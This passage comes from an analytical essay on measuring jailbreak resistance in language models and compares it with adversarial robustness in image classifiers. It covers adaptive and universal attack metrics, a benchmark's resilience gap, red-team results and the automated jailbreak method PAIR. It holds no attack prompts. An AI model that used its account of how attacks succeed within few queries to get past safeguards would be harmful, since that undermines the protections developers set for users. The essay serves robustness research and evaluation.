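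- Ready-made attacks: the average of s(a, r) over a fixed list of attacks and requests.
- Adaptive attacks: the average over r of the maximum over a of s(a, r), where the attacker picks the best attack for each request.
- Universal jailbreaks: the maximum over a of the average over r of s(a, r), where one attack has to serve for every request.

With the same attacks and requests, the adaptive figure is always at least as high as the other two. Suppose there are three requests and three attacks, and each attack works on only one request, different from the others. The adaptive success rate is 100%, but each attack alone works on only a third of the requests.

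Robust accuracy on images is the counterpart of the adaptive figure. It is the average accuracy across images after the worst change to each one. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this average is not a worst-case guarantee, because a real attacker may also be able to choose the image.

The benchmark from Maple and colleagues measures the first quantity. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, though they don't disclose which ones. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this 7.57-percentage-point difference the "resilience gap", and it resembles the gap between an image classifier's clean and robust accuracy.

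The resemblance does not hold for three of the models, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may always leave the image alone. A jailbreaker may likewise send the plain request, so a resilience gap measured against the worst-case attack could not be negative. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a model may have failed to understand the rewritten request or refused it because it looked like a jailbreak. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, which would leave the five larger ones with an average close to zero. That is evidence that the larger models resist these known techniques, but little evidence that they would resist new ones.

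The red-team tests of Claude models described earlier fit Rando and colleagues' distinction, because most attacks failed but sustained automated ones could still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the source of those tests, also reports that newer versions were not always more robust than older ones.

But dividing progress into average and worst cases leaves out how hard it is to find the worst case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible attacks work on an old model, and only one works on its successor. The average success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the worst case is unchanged because a working attack still exists. Someone who tries the attacks in random order needs about ten attempts on the old model and about 500 on the new one. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours in British government tests is the same kind of improvement.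 This improvement is lost if someone publishes the one attack that works, because the next person then needs only a single attempt until the developer fixes the weakness.

### Scoring a system that is costly to break

A chatbot might resist nearly all known jailbreaks, so that a skilled team needs a full day to find a universal one, and its operator might ban accounts that keep trying. Still, nobody could prove that the system is safe. How well it does on the problem listed in 2021 depends on how one reads that problem.

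| Reading of the problem | What counts as progress | Score for this chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark | Higher accuracy under small ℓp changes to a fixed set of images | None, because the test doesn't apply |
| A method | Models that withstand the strongest attack anyone can devise, or that come with a proof | A fail, because a working attack exists |
| A goal | Systems that attackers cannot easily turn to their own ends | Substantial credit, but not a solution |

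If the problem is defined by the benchmark, jailbreak resistance is plainly a different problem. But this reading fits the text by Hendrycks and colleagues worst, because they advised against concentrating too heavily on one simplified version of the problem.

On the method reading, the problem is the same and the chatbot fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on being hard to break, as cryptography does, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology. A day's work falls far short of that standard, so those who insist most firmly that jailbreaks are the old problem would give the chatbot one of its lowest scores. Rando and colleagues would probably call it average-case progress and ask how anyone could verify it. Requiring a proof would be stricter still. Nearly every AI product would fail, because according to NIST the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack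 the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on.

The goal reading has more support in the 2021 text than the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues set no target score, cited a paper about realistic attackers, and thought it might be practical to defend a private system against a limited number of queries. In their cybersecurity section, they described the aim of security as raising attackers' costs. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly argued that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if evading it is expensive enough. On this reading, the chatbot is progress on the listed problem, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not spell out this case under robustness.

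The credit depends on attacks staying difficult. A query limit has to be very tight to help by itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes PAIR, an automated method that uses one language model to jailbreak another and was designed to succeed within about twenty queries. An operator who allows hundreds of attempts before banning an account allows far more than PAIR was designed to need.

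If being the same problem means having the same goal, success on one task also doesn't count as success on the other. A filter that makes it harder to jailbreak a chatbot into answering weapons questions leaves a road-sign classifier as vulnerable as before. The two tasks overlap in chatbots that accept pictures, because their developers have to defend against both kinds of attack.
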